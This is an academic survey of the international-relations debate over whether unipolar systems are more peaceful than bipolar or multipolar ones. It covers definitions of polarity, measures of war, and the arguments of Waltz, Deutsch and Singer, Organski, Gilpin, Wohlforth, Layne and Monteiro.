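# Whether unipolar international systems are more peaceful than multipolar ones

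## What unipolar and multipolar mean, and how peace is measured

Polarity is the number of great powers in the international system. A unipolar system has one great power, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more. International relations scholars began to argue about polarity in the 1950s and 1960s, during the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. They debated whether two great powers would keep the peace better than several, and hardly any of them considered a system with only one. After the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal, scholars began to debate whether unipolar systems are more peaceful. Some hold that a single dominant power removes the great-power rivalry that led to the largest wars. Others answer that dominance leaves that power free to fight weaker states, and that the United States has often done so.

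This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about definitions. Two writers can accept the same list of wars and still disagree about whether the period was peaceful, because they count different things, or about whether it was unipolar, because they define a great power differently.

### Great powers, hegemony and empire

A great power, or pole, is a state able to fight prolonged wars far from home and to contend with any other state. This military definition is close to the one in Nuno Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), which called the United States the sole great power because no other state could sustain long military operations around the globe. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) uses an older and broader test, under which a pole holds an especially large share of the resources that states use to get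 their way. These are population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces and competent institutions, and a pole must excel in all of them at once. A system is unipolar when one state's overall share puts it "unambiguously in a class by itself". In the paper's figures for 2006, the United States had 27.5 per cent of world output at current prices and 46 per cent of world military spending, against 5.5 and 4 per cent for China.

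The two tests gave the same result in 2006. They can give different results for a state that grows rich before its forces can fight far from home, and China is the obvious example.

Both tests measure what a state has, not how often it gets its way. Ikenberry and colleagues insist that calling a system "unipolar" leaves open whether other states obey the strongest one, resent it or accept its lead.

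Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) sets three conditions for unipolarity. First, the system must consist of separate, legally equal states, each with its own government. This distinguishes unipolarity from empire. Rome and ancient Persia ruled other societies and played them off against one another, so a theory about how independent states balance (build up arms or alliances to offset a stronger state) does not fit them. Second, the system must be anarchic, meaning only that no government stands above the states. The strongest state cannot be everywhere, and others go their own way on matters they care about more than it does. Third, one state, the unipole, must be a great power with no competitor of its own rank.

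Unipolarity therefore has two limits. If a second great power appears, the system becomes bipolar. If the unipole grows strong enough to control how all other states behave abroad, it becomes a hegemon and the system becomes a hierarchy, to which Monteiro says his theory no longer applies. Many scholars use "hegemony" more loosely to mean leadership, and "hegemonic rivalry" to mean a contest over who leads. Short of hierarchy, the system remains anarchic however many poles it has. Waltz (2000), in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, regarded changes in polarity as large changes within the same kind of system.

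Some famous cases of dominance do not meet these conditions. Napoleon's France overran much of Europe but could not match the British navy. From 1945 to 1949, the United States had the world's largest economy, but the Soviet Union had the stronger conventional army in Eurasia.

### Three meanings of stability

The word "stability" is used throughout the debate, but its meaning has changed more than once. Monteiro traces the changes through the work of Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who did most to popularise polarity. In 1964 Waltz called a system stable if it lasted and adjusted to change peacefully. In 1979 he defined stability as durability alone. In 1993 he wrote that it had been a mistake to conflate durability with peace.

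After this correction, Waltz's *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993) described multipolarity as very stable, because several great powers survived almost any upheaval short of the Second World War, but also as prone to war. It described bipolarity as less stable but more peaceful. Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) returned to the 1964 usage, in which stability meant both durability and peace, and claimed both for American predominance. Monteiro's view that a unipolar system can last a long time and have frequent wars throughout explains why he avoids the word. An author who calls unipolarity stable may mean that it lasts, that it is peaceful, or both, and evidence that it lasts does not show that it is peaceful.

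### Six kinds of war

Monteiro distinguishes two ranks below the great powers. A major power cannot match the unipole's reach but can deter an attack by any state, today usually with nuclear weapons. He lists China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. A minor power cannot deter the unipole, a broad category that includes both Japan and the Pacific island of Niue. With great powers as the third rank, there are six possible pairings of enemies.

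| Belligerents | Example since 1990 |
|---|---|
| Great power and great power | Impossible while there is only one |
| Great power and major power | None |
| Great power and minor power | United States and Iraq, 2003 |
| Major power and major power | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Major power and minor power | Russia and Ukraine, from 2022 |
| Minor power and minor power | Ethiopia and Eritrea, 1998–2000 |

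So a period can have no war between great powers and still have wars in most of the other rows. This was true of the Cold War too. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and scholars who focused on this tended to call the system peaceful. But in the same period the United States fought in Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq fought each other for eight years.

The first row can also mislead. A unipolar system has only one great power, so by definition it cannot have a great-power war, and the absence of such wars is not evidence that unipolarity is peaceful. The war that most people fear, between the United States and China or Russia, belongs in the second row. Wohlforth's claim that unipolarity favours peace among the great powers avoids this problem because he uses "great powers" in a looser sense that includes China and Russia. His claim therefore covers the second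 and fourth rows, and events could prove it wrong.

The table has no row for civil wars. This is a serious gap, because a war between states can turn into a civil war. Wohlforth (2012), in *Review of Unrest Assured*, pointed out that the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq soon became campaigns on behalf of new governments against insurgents, and that those campaigns account for well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. Counting these campaigns as wars between states, or leaving them out, makes a large difference to any total.

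### Measures of peace

No one in this debate expects a world of independent states to be free of war; the claims are comparative, as Wohlforth says. He lists several ways to measure peace: the number of wars, the number of people killed, the chance that a given state is at war in a given year, the burden of military forces on the economy or the population, and the chance that any one person will die in organised violence, which he thinks is perhaps the best measure. Monteiro uses the share of years that great powers spend at war and the rate at which they enter wars.

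These measures can rank the same two periods in opposite order. Suppose one century has a single war with ten million dead, and another has twenty wars with ten thousand dead in each. The second century has twenty times as many wars, but the first has fifty times as many deaths. Which century counts as more peaceful depends on whether the reader is more worried about frequent small wars or a rare enormous one, and the data can't settle that.

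Raw totals are also misleading over long periods. The number of recognised states has grown from about two dozen in 1816 to more than 190 now, so far more pairs of states could fight. World population has more than tripled since 1950, so a war that kills the same number of people now kills a smaller share of humanity. Measuring the chance that a given state is at war corrects for the growth in the number of states, and measuring deaths per head corrects for population growth.

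Monteiro corrects for differences in the number of great powers between periods by counting great-power years, each of which is one great power existing for one year. His tables contain 791 of them for the multipolar period, 88 for the bipolar period and 22 for the unipolar period up to 2011. Because the unipolar base is so small, one more year of American war adds 4.5 percentage points to the share of unipolar great-power years spent at war, while one more year of war by one great power adds about 0.13 points to the multipolar share. The measure also leaves out wars in which no great power takes part.

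The chance of a war among the leading states is harder to estimate than any of these, because such wars are rare and a period without one can still have been very dangerous. If the chance were 2 per cent a year, 36 years without such a war (1990 through 2025) would still occur nearly half the time. Any estimate of that risk has to rely on theory or on much longer stretches of history.

Most counts of wars come from two datasets. The Correlates of War project, which began at the University of Michigan in the 1960s, lists wars from 1816 onward. It keeps separate lists for wars between states, wars within states, wars that states fight against non-state opponents abroad, and wars among non-state groups. It counts a conflict between states as a war when at least 1,000 combatants die in battle within twelve months. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden records an armed conflict when there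 are at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, and classifies it as a war when there are at least 1,000. A border clash that kills 200 soldiers would therefore be an armed conflict in the Uppsala data but would not appear in the Correlates of War list of wars.

Uppsala's record of conflicts involving states starts in 1946 and, on the usual dating, includes no multipolar years. Scholars can use it to compare the period of American predominance with the Cold War, but for comparisons with the world before 1945 they depend on the Correlates of War, which has a higher threshold.

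### Dating the periods

Ikenberry and colleagues report that scholars broadly agree there were four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s. Monteiro classifies the system as multipolar from 1816 to 1945, bipolar from 1946 to 1989 and unipolar from 1990. The year 1816 is only when the data begin.

The number of wars counted under unipolarity depends on when the period starts. Monteiro ends the Cold War in the autumn of 1989, when Moscow let its client states in Eastern Europe choose their own course, but the Soviet Union lasted until December 1991. His list of four interstate wars for the United States under unipolarity therefore includes the Gulf War of early 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Starting the period with the Soviet dissolution would leave three. Waltz would have started it later still. He argued in a 1993 article that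 bipolarity endured in an altered form, because Russia could still look after itself and no new great power had emerged.

### Whether the system is still unipolar

Scholars agree much less about the present. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argued that the United States had become less dominant over twenty years but remained well ahead of China and very far ahead of everyone else, and that great powers still did not balance against one another as they had in earlier systems. They called this "partial unipolarity", to distinguish it from the total unipolarity of the 1990s. Under total unipolarity, China and Russia would not challenge the existing order even in small ways. Now they test it and can win when they choose easy targets, as Russia did in Crimea.

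Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, replied that they had defined a pole too strictly. Great powers have never been equals. Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan were much weaker than the strongest states of their day, but historians count them as poles because they could influence the calculations of other leading states and put up a serious fight in a war. China's technology is good enough to pass that test, even if it is not the best. Shifrinson also noted that, even with a defence budget near a trillion dollars, the United States is recruiting India and Japan against China, and that officials and experts in Washington say it can no longer meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time.

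Brooks and Wohlforth answered that by this standard Ukraine, Iran and North Korea would all be poles, and the Cold War would have had half a dozen. This objection is fair, because a definition that makes every system multipolar cannot explain any difference between systems. But Shifrinson's historical cases also raise a problem for Brooks and Wohlforth. If a pole must be roughly equal to the leading state, Austria-Hungary was not a pole in 1914, and the period usually used as the multipolar comparison for today becomes less clearly multipolar. Any threshold must be applied equally to 1914, 1970 and today.

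Three other critics in the same exchange were less concerned with how high to set the threshold for a pole. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, wanted to count the European Union as a pole, since its economy was $17.8 trillion against China's $19.4 trillion. Brooks and Wohlforth disagreed because the Union has no single command over its members' forces. The Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan argued that polarity is now partly a matter of perception because it depends on how states see their own choices. The political scientist Robert Keohane accepted Brooks and Wohlforth's description of the balance of power but doubted its use. He thought a war between the United States and China would most likely grow out of an escalating dispute, for instance over Taiwan, which is hard to predict by comparing resources.

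Political leaders have mostly sided with the critics. *Assumption Testing*, a 2023 report from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, found the unipolar view increasingly out of step with what leaders around the world were saying. In January 2025 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called unipolarity an anomaly produced by the end of the Cold War. Such statements are weak evidence about capabilities, though, since governments have reasons to announce a multipolar world whether or not they live in one. An article in IP Quarterly, a German foreign-policy magazine, observes that the US government describes one kind of system but still acts as if it were in another.

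By early 2026, the conduct of the second Trump administration had provided new evidence for those who argue that the world is still unipolar. One of them is the Indian analyst C. Raja Mohan, whom Fair Observer quotes in a critical reply. He argues that no other state or bloc has mounted a credible challenge to the United States, and that talk of multipolarity has only freed it to use its power more aggressively. His evidence is how others responded to American pressure, which concerns influence in the sense of Ikenberry and colleagues and only indirectly supports a claim about resources.

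The dispute over whether unipolarity has ended mainly affects how recent wars are classified. Even Shifrinson accepts that unipolarity once existed, and few would deny that the 1990s and 2000s were unipolar. But the war in Ukraine falls within the unipolar period on Brooks and Wohlforth's dating and after it on Shifrinson's.

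## Arguments about how the number of great powers affects war

Scholars who defended unipolarity after the Cold War adopted some of the reasoning from the older debate about bipolar and multipolar systems and rejected the rest. Almost all the arguments on every side concern wars among the strongest states rather than wars between strong and weak ones.

### Several great powers and divided attention

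In the early 1960s, most writers on diplomacy accepted that wars become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards several. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, Deutsch and Singer (1964) used simple arithmetic to try to explain why this would be so.

One argument that having more great powers makes war less likely starts with the number of relationships among them. N great powers form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so three powers form 3 pairs and five form 10. In a world of two camps, every quarrel sets the same governments against each other, and each side comes to see the other as the enemy. As the pairs multiply, a government finds that its opponent over a border is its partner over trade, so it has reasons not to push any one quarrel too far. Political scientists call these overlapping divisions cross-cutting cleavages.

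Deutsch and Singer's other argument was that a government can pay less attention to each great power when there are more of them. If there are N great powers and a government divides its attention equally among the others, each receives a share of 1/(N−1), which is 50 per cent with three powers and 25 per cent with five. Deutsch and Singer supposed that a government must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it moves towards armed conflict, so with enough powers, no rival would receive that much. They expected arms races to slow for the same reason. In the model of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, each state arms in response to the other's weapons. With five powers, a state has to respond only to the part of a rival's arsenal that threatens it.

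| Great powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Pairs × attention | Pairs × attention squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | undefined | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 33% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |

But adding powers also adds pairs that can fight. If the risk of war within a pair is proportional to the share of attention that one government gives the other, the total risk is proportional to the number of pairs multiplied by that share. For N powers that divide their attention equally, this comes to N/2, so the risk rises as powers are added. If war instead requires close attention from both governments, so that the risk follows the square of the share, the total falls slowly. Several powers are safer than two only if the risk within each pair drops faster than the attention does. That would happen if war required a minimum share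 of attention, but Deutsch and Singer assumed this minimum and did not measure it. Real governments also don't divide their attention equally. Before 1914, France and Germany watched each other far more closely than an equal split would suggest.

The arithmetic does not cover a system with one great power, because there are no pairs to count and the formula for attention divides by zero. It therefore does not predict peace in that case. Deutsch and Singer's definition of stability also excludes such a system. They called a system stable if it was likely to keep its essential characteristics, if most of its members survived, if no large-scale war occurred and if no single nation became dominant. A unipolar system fails the last condition even if it has no wars.

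They also did not think a multipolar system would last for ever, because powers drop out over time. They cited the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. But they judged a tight bipolar system more dangerous in both the short and the long run, and hoped that a move towards several powers would allow time to find a better basis for world order, provided nuclear weapons did not spread too fast.

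### Two great powers and the danger of allies

Kenneth Waltz defended bipolarity in the same year, drawing the opposite conclusion from divided attention. He argued that a government with four rivals may misjudge which of them threatens it, how strong each one is and who will help whom. When there are only two great powers, each knows where the danger lies and cannot wait for another state to deal with it.

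Waltz took the Cold War as his example. *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) summarises his argument that the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other because each could absorb a nuclear attack and still strike back. Each was also so much stronger than its allies that it could restrain them. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States made them withdraw. It could risk angering them because its safety did not depend on either.

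Waltz admitted that bipolarity encouraged overreaction, because each superpower tended to treat any change anywhere as its own gain or loss. He considered this a lesser evil than miscalculation, since overreaction led to wasted money and limited wars, while miscalculation could lead to a general war. But the limited wars included Korea and Vietnam, and Wohlforth (2012) noted that many scholars think the superpowers' efforts to balance each other made regional conflicts far deadlier. Waltz's argument is therefore a reason to expect fewer world wars under bipolarity, but not fewer deaths in limited wars.

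Waltz worried most about alliances in multipolar systems. Great powers of roughly equal strength need one another, and this can lead them to do too much or too little for an ally. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, called these errors chain-ganging and buck-passing. In chain-ganging, a state follows a reckless ally into war because its own security depends on that ally. In buck-passing, a state leaves others to resist an aggressor, hoping to avoid the burden of fighting.

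The usual example of chain-ganging is 1914. Germany felt surrounded, and Austria-Hungary was its only real ally in Europe. When Austria-Hungary quarrelled with Serbia over the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Germany promised unconditional support. Austria-Hungary prepared to invade, Russia mobilised, and Germany put its war plan into effect. Wayman saw the same pattern in the Peloponnesian War of the fifth century BC. Athens could not let Corinth gain control of Corcyra's navy, and Sparta could not do without Corinth's wealth, so a dispute between two lesser cities drew in both great ones. The 1930s are the usual example of buck-passing, because Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would stop Hitler.

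Waltz could not predict which of the two errors states would make, so Christensen and Snyder added another variable, whether leaders believe that attackers or defenders have the military advantage. Leaders who expect a fast attack to succeed are afraid to let an ally fall, since the war may be over before they can make up the loss. Leaders who trust in defence think it is safe to wait. This explains the difference between 1914 and the 1930s, but it also weakens the case for explaining war by polarity, because both systems were multipolar and the difference came from leaders' beliefs about attack and defence.

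A unipole largely avoids both problems because it does not need any single ally to survive, but its allies may still face them. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applied the theory to America's allies in Asia and expected the rivalry between Washington and Beijing to leave those allies less room to stay on good terms with both.

Wayman thought Waltz and his opponents were partly talking about different things. Waltz was interested in how power is distributed among states, while Deutsch and Singer's point about cross-cutting cleavages depends on how states line up as friends and enemies. The two have combined in different ways in Europe. During the Second World War, several great powers fought in two hostile camps. In the early 1950s there were two superpowers and two tight camps, and by the early 1970s the camps had loosened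 but the superpowers remained. Wayman expected wars to stay smaller when two states held most of the power, because each could abandon a reckless ally. He expected wars to be more frequent when two tight camps faced each other, because few neutral states were left to mediate. His correlations fitted both expectations for the twentieth century, but only the one about power for the nineteenth.

His distinction also applies to a system with one great power. The United States could be the only great power while the other states formed hostile camps or while few of them did, and the danger of war would differ a good deal between the two cases.

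### Parity between a leader and a challenger

Waltz, like most balance-of-power theorists, believed that a state strong enough to dominate the others threatens them and that they will resist it. In his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, the American political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued instead that peace is most secure when one satisfied state is far ahead, and that war is most likely when a rival catches up.

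His theory, now called power transition theory, starts with countries industrialising at different times, so that some grow quickly while the leader grows slowly. The leader and its friends have already made rules that suit them. A state that rises later had no part in making those rules and may be dissatisfied with them, but it can do little about this until it is nearly as strong as the leader and can hope to win a war. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, distinguished two ways the war may then begin. The challenger may attack to gain benefits that match its new strength, or the declining leader may attack first, while it still has the advantage.

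Robert Gilpin reached a similar conclusion in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), though he reasoned more like an economist. He argued that a state tries to change the international system as long as it expects to gain more than it spends. Eventually further expansion costs as much as it brings in, and the leading state stops expanding and runs the order it has made. Its position then erodes as the cost of defending that order rises, foreigners learn its techniques, and its own citizens come to prefer consumption to arms and investment. Borders, rules and prestige still reflect the old distribution of power after the real one has changed. Gilpin thought that states had usually brought these arrangements back into line with power through "hegemonic war", in which the leader and its challengers fight with almost unlimited means over who will govern the system. He used "hegemonic" loosely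 to mean leadership, and acknowledged that no state had ever completely controlled an international system.

Both theories are about the gap between the strongest state and the next, and only indirectly about the number of great powers. They hold that peace is most secure when the leading state is far ahead, and that the risk of war rises toward its highest point as that lead shrinks. This contradicts Waltz, who considered two equal powers the best arrangement available. The Cold War cannot settle the disagreement, because the Soviet Union matched the United States in nuclear weapons but never in economic output. Waltz could therefore count the long peace as a success for bipolarity, while Organski's followers could count it as a case in which the challenger never caught up.

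Levy doubted that a shift in power is ever enough to cause war without some other quarrel. He regarded Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 as the clearest case of an attack that a shift in power prompted almost by itself, but he thought Israel would probably not have used force if the reactor had been in Egypt, or if Shimon Peres had been prime minister instead of Menachem Begin. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without a war between them. Organski could explain this by saying that the Americans were content with the existing order, but it is easy to decide afterwards that a challenger was satisfied because it did not fight.

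Scholars have also disagreed about which wars these theories need to explain. Levy's *Theories of General War* (1985) compared scholars' lists of these wars and found large differences. The historian Arnold Toynbee classed the Second World War as only a "supplemental" war. Organski and Jacek Kugler required each major war to have more battle deaths than any war before it, but two of the five wars they chose did not meet this requirement.

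### Order as a public good

Organski and Gilpin explain why nobody attacks a leader with a large lead. Other writers argued that the leader also benefits other countries. The idea comes from Charles Kindleberger, an American economic historian. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy. Britain had once done this but no longer could, and the United States, which could have, was unwilling. A stabiliser would have kept its market open to goods that nobody else was buying, continued to lend abroad in bad times and supplied cash in a banking panic.

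This was a theory of the world economy, and war was not central to it. In the following decade, political scientists generalised it as hegemonic stability theory. They described open trade and stable money as public goods, which a country can enjoy without helping to pay for them. Every country is tempted to let others pay, but a large enough one will pay anyway. Suppose that order costs 10 units a year to maintain and brings benefits worth 40, which countries share in proportion to the size of their economies. A country with half of the world economy gains 20, so it will pay the whole 10 if it has to. If there are five equal countries instead, each gains 8, so none of them will pay 10 alone.

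The theory needs a further step to explain peace. In one version, the leader guards sea routes and protects its friends, providing security just as it provides stable money. In another, the leader keeps markets open, countries grow rich through trade, and war becomes too expensive. Levy observed that most versions of the theory barely address war, and he was cautious about the trade argument. Countries already at peace tend to trade more, and a leader that promotes both peace and trade could make trade look like the cause of peace when it is not.

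Duncan Snidal criticised the theory in his 1985 article *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory*. He pointed out that a few states may do together what none of them would do alone. In the example with five equal countries, any two that share the cost pay 5 each and gain 8 each, so order can survive a leader's decline. He also argued that many of the benefits are not public goods, because a leader can close its market to some countries. A leader can also force others to contribute. Its rule then begins to resemble taxation, and whether smaller states gain overall depends on how much it takes from them.

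Snidal's objection matters even more for security than for trade. A navy that keeps sea routes open protects nearly everyone's ships, but an American promise to defend Japan doesn't protect Georgia. If peace comes from protection, a dominant power can choose which states to protect and pressure them by threatening to withdraw.

### Wohlforth's case for a clear lead

Despite these theories, the usual view in the 1990s was that unipolarity would be short and violent. Wohlforth challenged this view in 1999, arguing that a leading state with a large enough advantage would face no challenger and could help keep the peace among other states.

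He first considered rivalry for leadership. In earlier systems, states fought partly because they disagreed about which was stronger, and each had some reason to expect victory. After 1991, the United States led in economic, military and technological power at the same time. No government could reasonably hope to replace it by force, and other governments could see this without fighting a war. The parity that Organski considered dangerous was therefore a long way off.

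Wohlforth argued that once the strongest state's power passes a certain threshold, counterbalancing it becomes prohibitively expensive. In 2006, according to figures from Ikenberry and colleagues, the United States spent $528.6 billion on defence, while China and Russia together spent $84.2 billion. To match the American budget, the two would have had to multiply their spending by more than six, to about 15 per cent of their combined output at market exchange rates, or roughly half that share at purchasing-power parity, which allows for lower prices. The United States itself spent nearly 10 per cent of its output on defence in the peak years of the Cold War, from 1950 to 1970. Balancing would therefore have been extremely expensive in 2006, though not beyond what determined states have sometimes paid. It has become less expensive since then as China's economy has grown.

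A coalition could share the burden, but Wohlforth thought coalitions were a poor substitute for a single strong state. Their members have separate commands and aims, and each is tempted to leave the work to the others, which is buck-passing again. Geography makes it even harder for a coalition to work. The United States lies between two oceans, while China, Russia and Japan are close together. If one of them arms against the United States, its neighbours are likely to feel threatened first and may turn to Washington for help.

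Wohlforth reasoned that other leading states have less need to arm against one another when a strong outside power protects them, and that this power can step in when a regional dispute threatens to grow. Germany and Japan, for example, can rely on American protection and do without nuclear weapons of their own. This is close to the idea that a leading state supplies public goods, except that the good here is security rather than stable money.

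In *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009), Wohlforth gave another reason why unipolar systems may be more peaceful. States want rank as well as safety, and one state can rise in rank only if another falls. When several powers are roughly equal, their order is unclear. One may have the best army and another the largest fleet, so each can claim a high rank by the measure on which it does best. Such disputes are hard to settle by compromise, and in his view they helped cause the Crimean War of 1853. When a single state leads on every measure, there is much less to dispute about the top ranks. Wohlforth expected dissatisfied states in such a system to seek recognition in less dangerous ways, such as diplomacy.

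Wohlforth's argument about status is plausible for competition over first place, but less so for lower ranks. Under a clear ranking, a former superpower can see how far it has fallen. At a 2007 conference in Munich, Vladimir Putin called the unipolar model unacceptable, and the following year Russia went to war with Georgia. This does not refute Wohlforth, because Russia was not trying to replace the United States as the leading state, but it does suggest that states can still quarrel over rank when they cannot reach first place.

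### Whether other states balance against a unipole

Waltz doubted that unipolarity could last. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he argued that a dominant state tends to misuse its power and to take on so many tasks abroad that it weakens itself. He added that even if it shows restraint, weaker states must worry about its future behavior. He expected them to restore a balance of power but would not say when. Christopher Layne, another American realist, had predicted in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that new great powers would end unipolarity between about 2000 and 2010.

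In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne conceded that he and Waltz had been wrong to expect a quick return to multipolarity. They had not foreseen that second-rank states would feel pressure to side with the United States as well as to balance against it. Internal problems also held back Russia, China, Germany and Japan. And they had overlooked how much harder it is to balance against a state that is already dominant than against one that is still rising. But Layne stood by the reasoning behind the prediction and suggested that China's rise was gradually confirming it. China has since grown a great deal, which counts in his favour. However, if a theorist cannot say how long a balance takes to form, the fact that one has not yet formed cannot disprove the theory.

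More worryingly, Layne claimed that a dominant state keeps expanding even when it only wants to protect what it has. (He calls the United States a "hegemon", meaning a unipole that sets out to impose order.) He quoted Alcibiades, who persuaded the Athenians to launch a disastrous attack on Sicily by telling them that they had to extend their empire or risk being ruled by others. Layne saw the same thinking in a 1992 Pentagon planning document, which made preventing the emergence of new rivals in Europe and East Asia an aim of American strategy.

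Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, answered that the American lead had widened since the columnist Charles Krauthammer announced a "unipolar moment" in 1990, and that no countries had formed a military alliance to oppose the United States. Over that period, the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's decline accelerated, Japan stagnated and the American economy boomed.

The disagreement may be partly about what kind of power other states fear. Levy pointed out that balance-of-power theorists usually have European land armies in mind. They describe coalitions against the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, all of whom could march into their neighbours' territory. States did not combine in the same way against nineteenth-century Britain, an island with a large navy and a small army. Theorists of hegemony usually have finance, trade and sea power in mind. Both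 groups could therefore be right, since Europe may be safest when its armies balance one another, and the wider world may be safest with one leading economic and naval power. On this view, the lack of an alliance against the United States is much less surprising than Layne and Waltz found it.

Other scholars replied that balancing had begun, but in a milder form. The political scientist Robert Pape argued in a 2005 article, *Soft Balancing against the United States*, that states were using non-military means to delay and frustrate American policy. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, France, Germany and Russia opposed it at the United Nations Security Council, and Turkey refused to let American ground forces attack from its territory. Pape thought that such cooperation could build trust among states and prepare the way for military alliances. Layne described two other forms of balancing.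 In economic prebalancing, a state such as China closes the economic and technological gap with the United States before entering an arms race. In leash-slipping, an ally of the United States builds up its forces so that it can act independently, though it does not fear an American attack.

Brooks and Wohlforth objected in the same year that opposition to American policy was too easily labelled "soft balancing". Governments oppose American policies because they disagree with them, because their voters do or because they have money at stake, and they did so long before 1991. France and Germany could think the invasion of Iraq was a mistake without wanting to reduce American power in general. Showing that a state is balancing requires showing that it would have supported the same policy from a weaker country. Pape's examples do not show this, and the alliances he thought might follow had not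 formed by 2023, when Brooks and Wohlforth returned to the question.

Soft balancing did not stop the war in Iraq. Waltz warned that a dominant state would misuse its power and that other states would combine against it. The evidence on the second point favors Brooks and Wohlforth. But if other states don't balance against the dominant state, they don't restrain it, and the danger that it will misuse its power becomes more serious. The weaker the opposition, the more Wohlforth's case for peace depends on how the dominant state chooses to act.

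### The need for an engaged unipole

Wohlforth's argument depends on the unipole's choices in another way. An American lead can discourage rivals even if the United States does very little, but to settle regional disputes it must keep forces abroad, honour its promises to allies and take an interest in quarrels far from home. In 1999 Wohlforth named an American failure to stay involved as the main threat to the system, though he still presented peace mostly as a result of how power was distributed.

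In 2012, after Monteiro had criticised the argument that unipolarity brings peace, Wohlforth conceded that it was incomplete. He wrote that unipolarity makes rivalry for leadership and balancing against the leader very unlikely, but that this does not fully explain why there has been so little conflict among major powers. A full explanation, he argued, must also include the unipole's decision to provide security in the most important regions. Ikenberry and colleagues had already written that polarity is at best one necessary part of an explanation.

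A unipole can change such a policy without losing power. If the United States brought its forces home from Asia, it would still have the largest military budget in the world. Japan and South Korea would have to defend themselves, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and China and North Korea would respond. The system would be as unipolar as before on any measure of resources, but these states would have new reasons to fear one another. Kindleberger argued that the United States had the means to lead in the 1930s but chose not to.

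Governments also learn from experience. Wohlforth noted that after the wars in Korea and Vietnam, the United States turned from direct intervention to proxy wars and covert operations, although the system was still bipolar. He thought the Iraq war might have a similar effect under unipolarity, since a unipolar system permits such interventions but doesn't require them.

American engagement abroad has a drawback that Wohlforth's 1999 argument did not take into account. The forces that reassure Japan and Germany can also be used against governments that defy the United States, and American commitments abroad give it more occasions to use them. Wohlforth accepted that his earlier theory covered only conflict among major powers and did not explicitly address how they would deal with minor ones.

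## The argument that a sole great power fights weaker states

Nuno Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, built his theory of unipolarity around the conflicts that Wohlforth's theory left out. Monteiro agrees with Wohlforth that unipolarity rules out great-power war and rivalry for leadership. But he argues that the same imbalance of power leaves weak states exposed if they are on bad terms with the unipole, and that the unipole will often go to war with them. He made this argument in his 2011 article and extended it in his 2014 book.

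### A threatened state without a sponsor

During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could ask the other for arms, money and perhaps troops. A quarrel between two small states could draw in a superpower on each side. Small disputes therefore tended to grow into confrontations between the superpowers, and fear of this made each superpower more careful with the other's clients. In a unipolar system, a state threatened by the unipole has no other great power to turn to. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore."

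Russia and China remain major powers, but Monteiro does not expect them to protect weaker states from the unipole. Their nuclear weapons already keep them safe, they gain from good relations with the unipole, and they lack the forces to defend a distant client. Serbia counted on Russian support during the Kosovo war of 1999, but Russia eventually pressed it to accept a settlement. The argument fits less well with Syria, where Russia sent its air force to rescue the government in 2015.

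This explains why Monteiro requires a great power to be able to fight far from home. In a roundtable on his book (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), Christopher Layne objected that by this test Prussia and Habsburg Austria were never great powers, and the Soviet Union became one only in the 1960s. Monteiro replied that the Soviet army could already advance into Western Europe and the Middle East in the late 1940s, and that definitions can only be more or less useful. His definition suits his argument because a state that can defend only its own territory cannot protect a weaker state such as Iraq.

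He calls the position of a weak state that faces the unipole alone "extreme self-help". Weak states in any system live under anarchy, cannot be sure what others intend and cannot deter a great power, but only unipolarity rules out a great-power ally.

### Defensive dominance

Monteiro defines the existing order by three things: borders, the alignments of states and the distribution of power. Under defensive dominance, the unipole tries to preserve all three. Under offensive dominance, it tries to change at least one in its own favour, and under disengagement it lets others change them. These categories are broad. Defensive dominance, for example, includes both working through international institutions to keep the peace and offshore balancing, in which the unipole avoids standing commitments abroad and intervenes only to stop a rival from rising.

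Monteiro thinks a unipole will fight wars even if it only wants to preserve the existing order, because other governments cannot be sure that it will stay content, and no rival would stop it if its aims changed. Most governments respond by accommodating it, but a few do not, often because of a local quarrel. The unipole makes allies in each region to preserve the order, and those allies have enemies. A government whose main enemy is under American protection has little to gain from the existing order and will take larger risks to change it. Monteiro compares such governments to Japan in 1941 and to Egypt and Syria in 1973, which attacked stronger enemies because they found the situation unacceptable.

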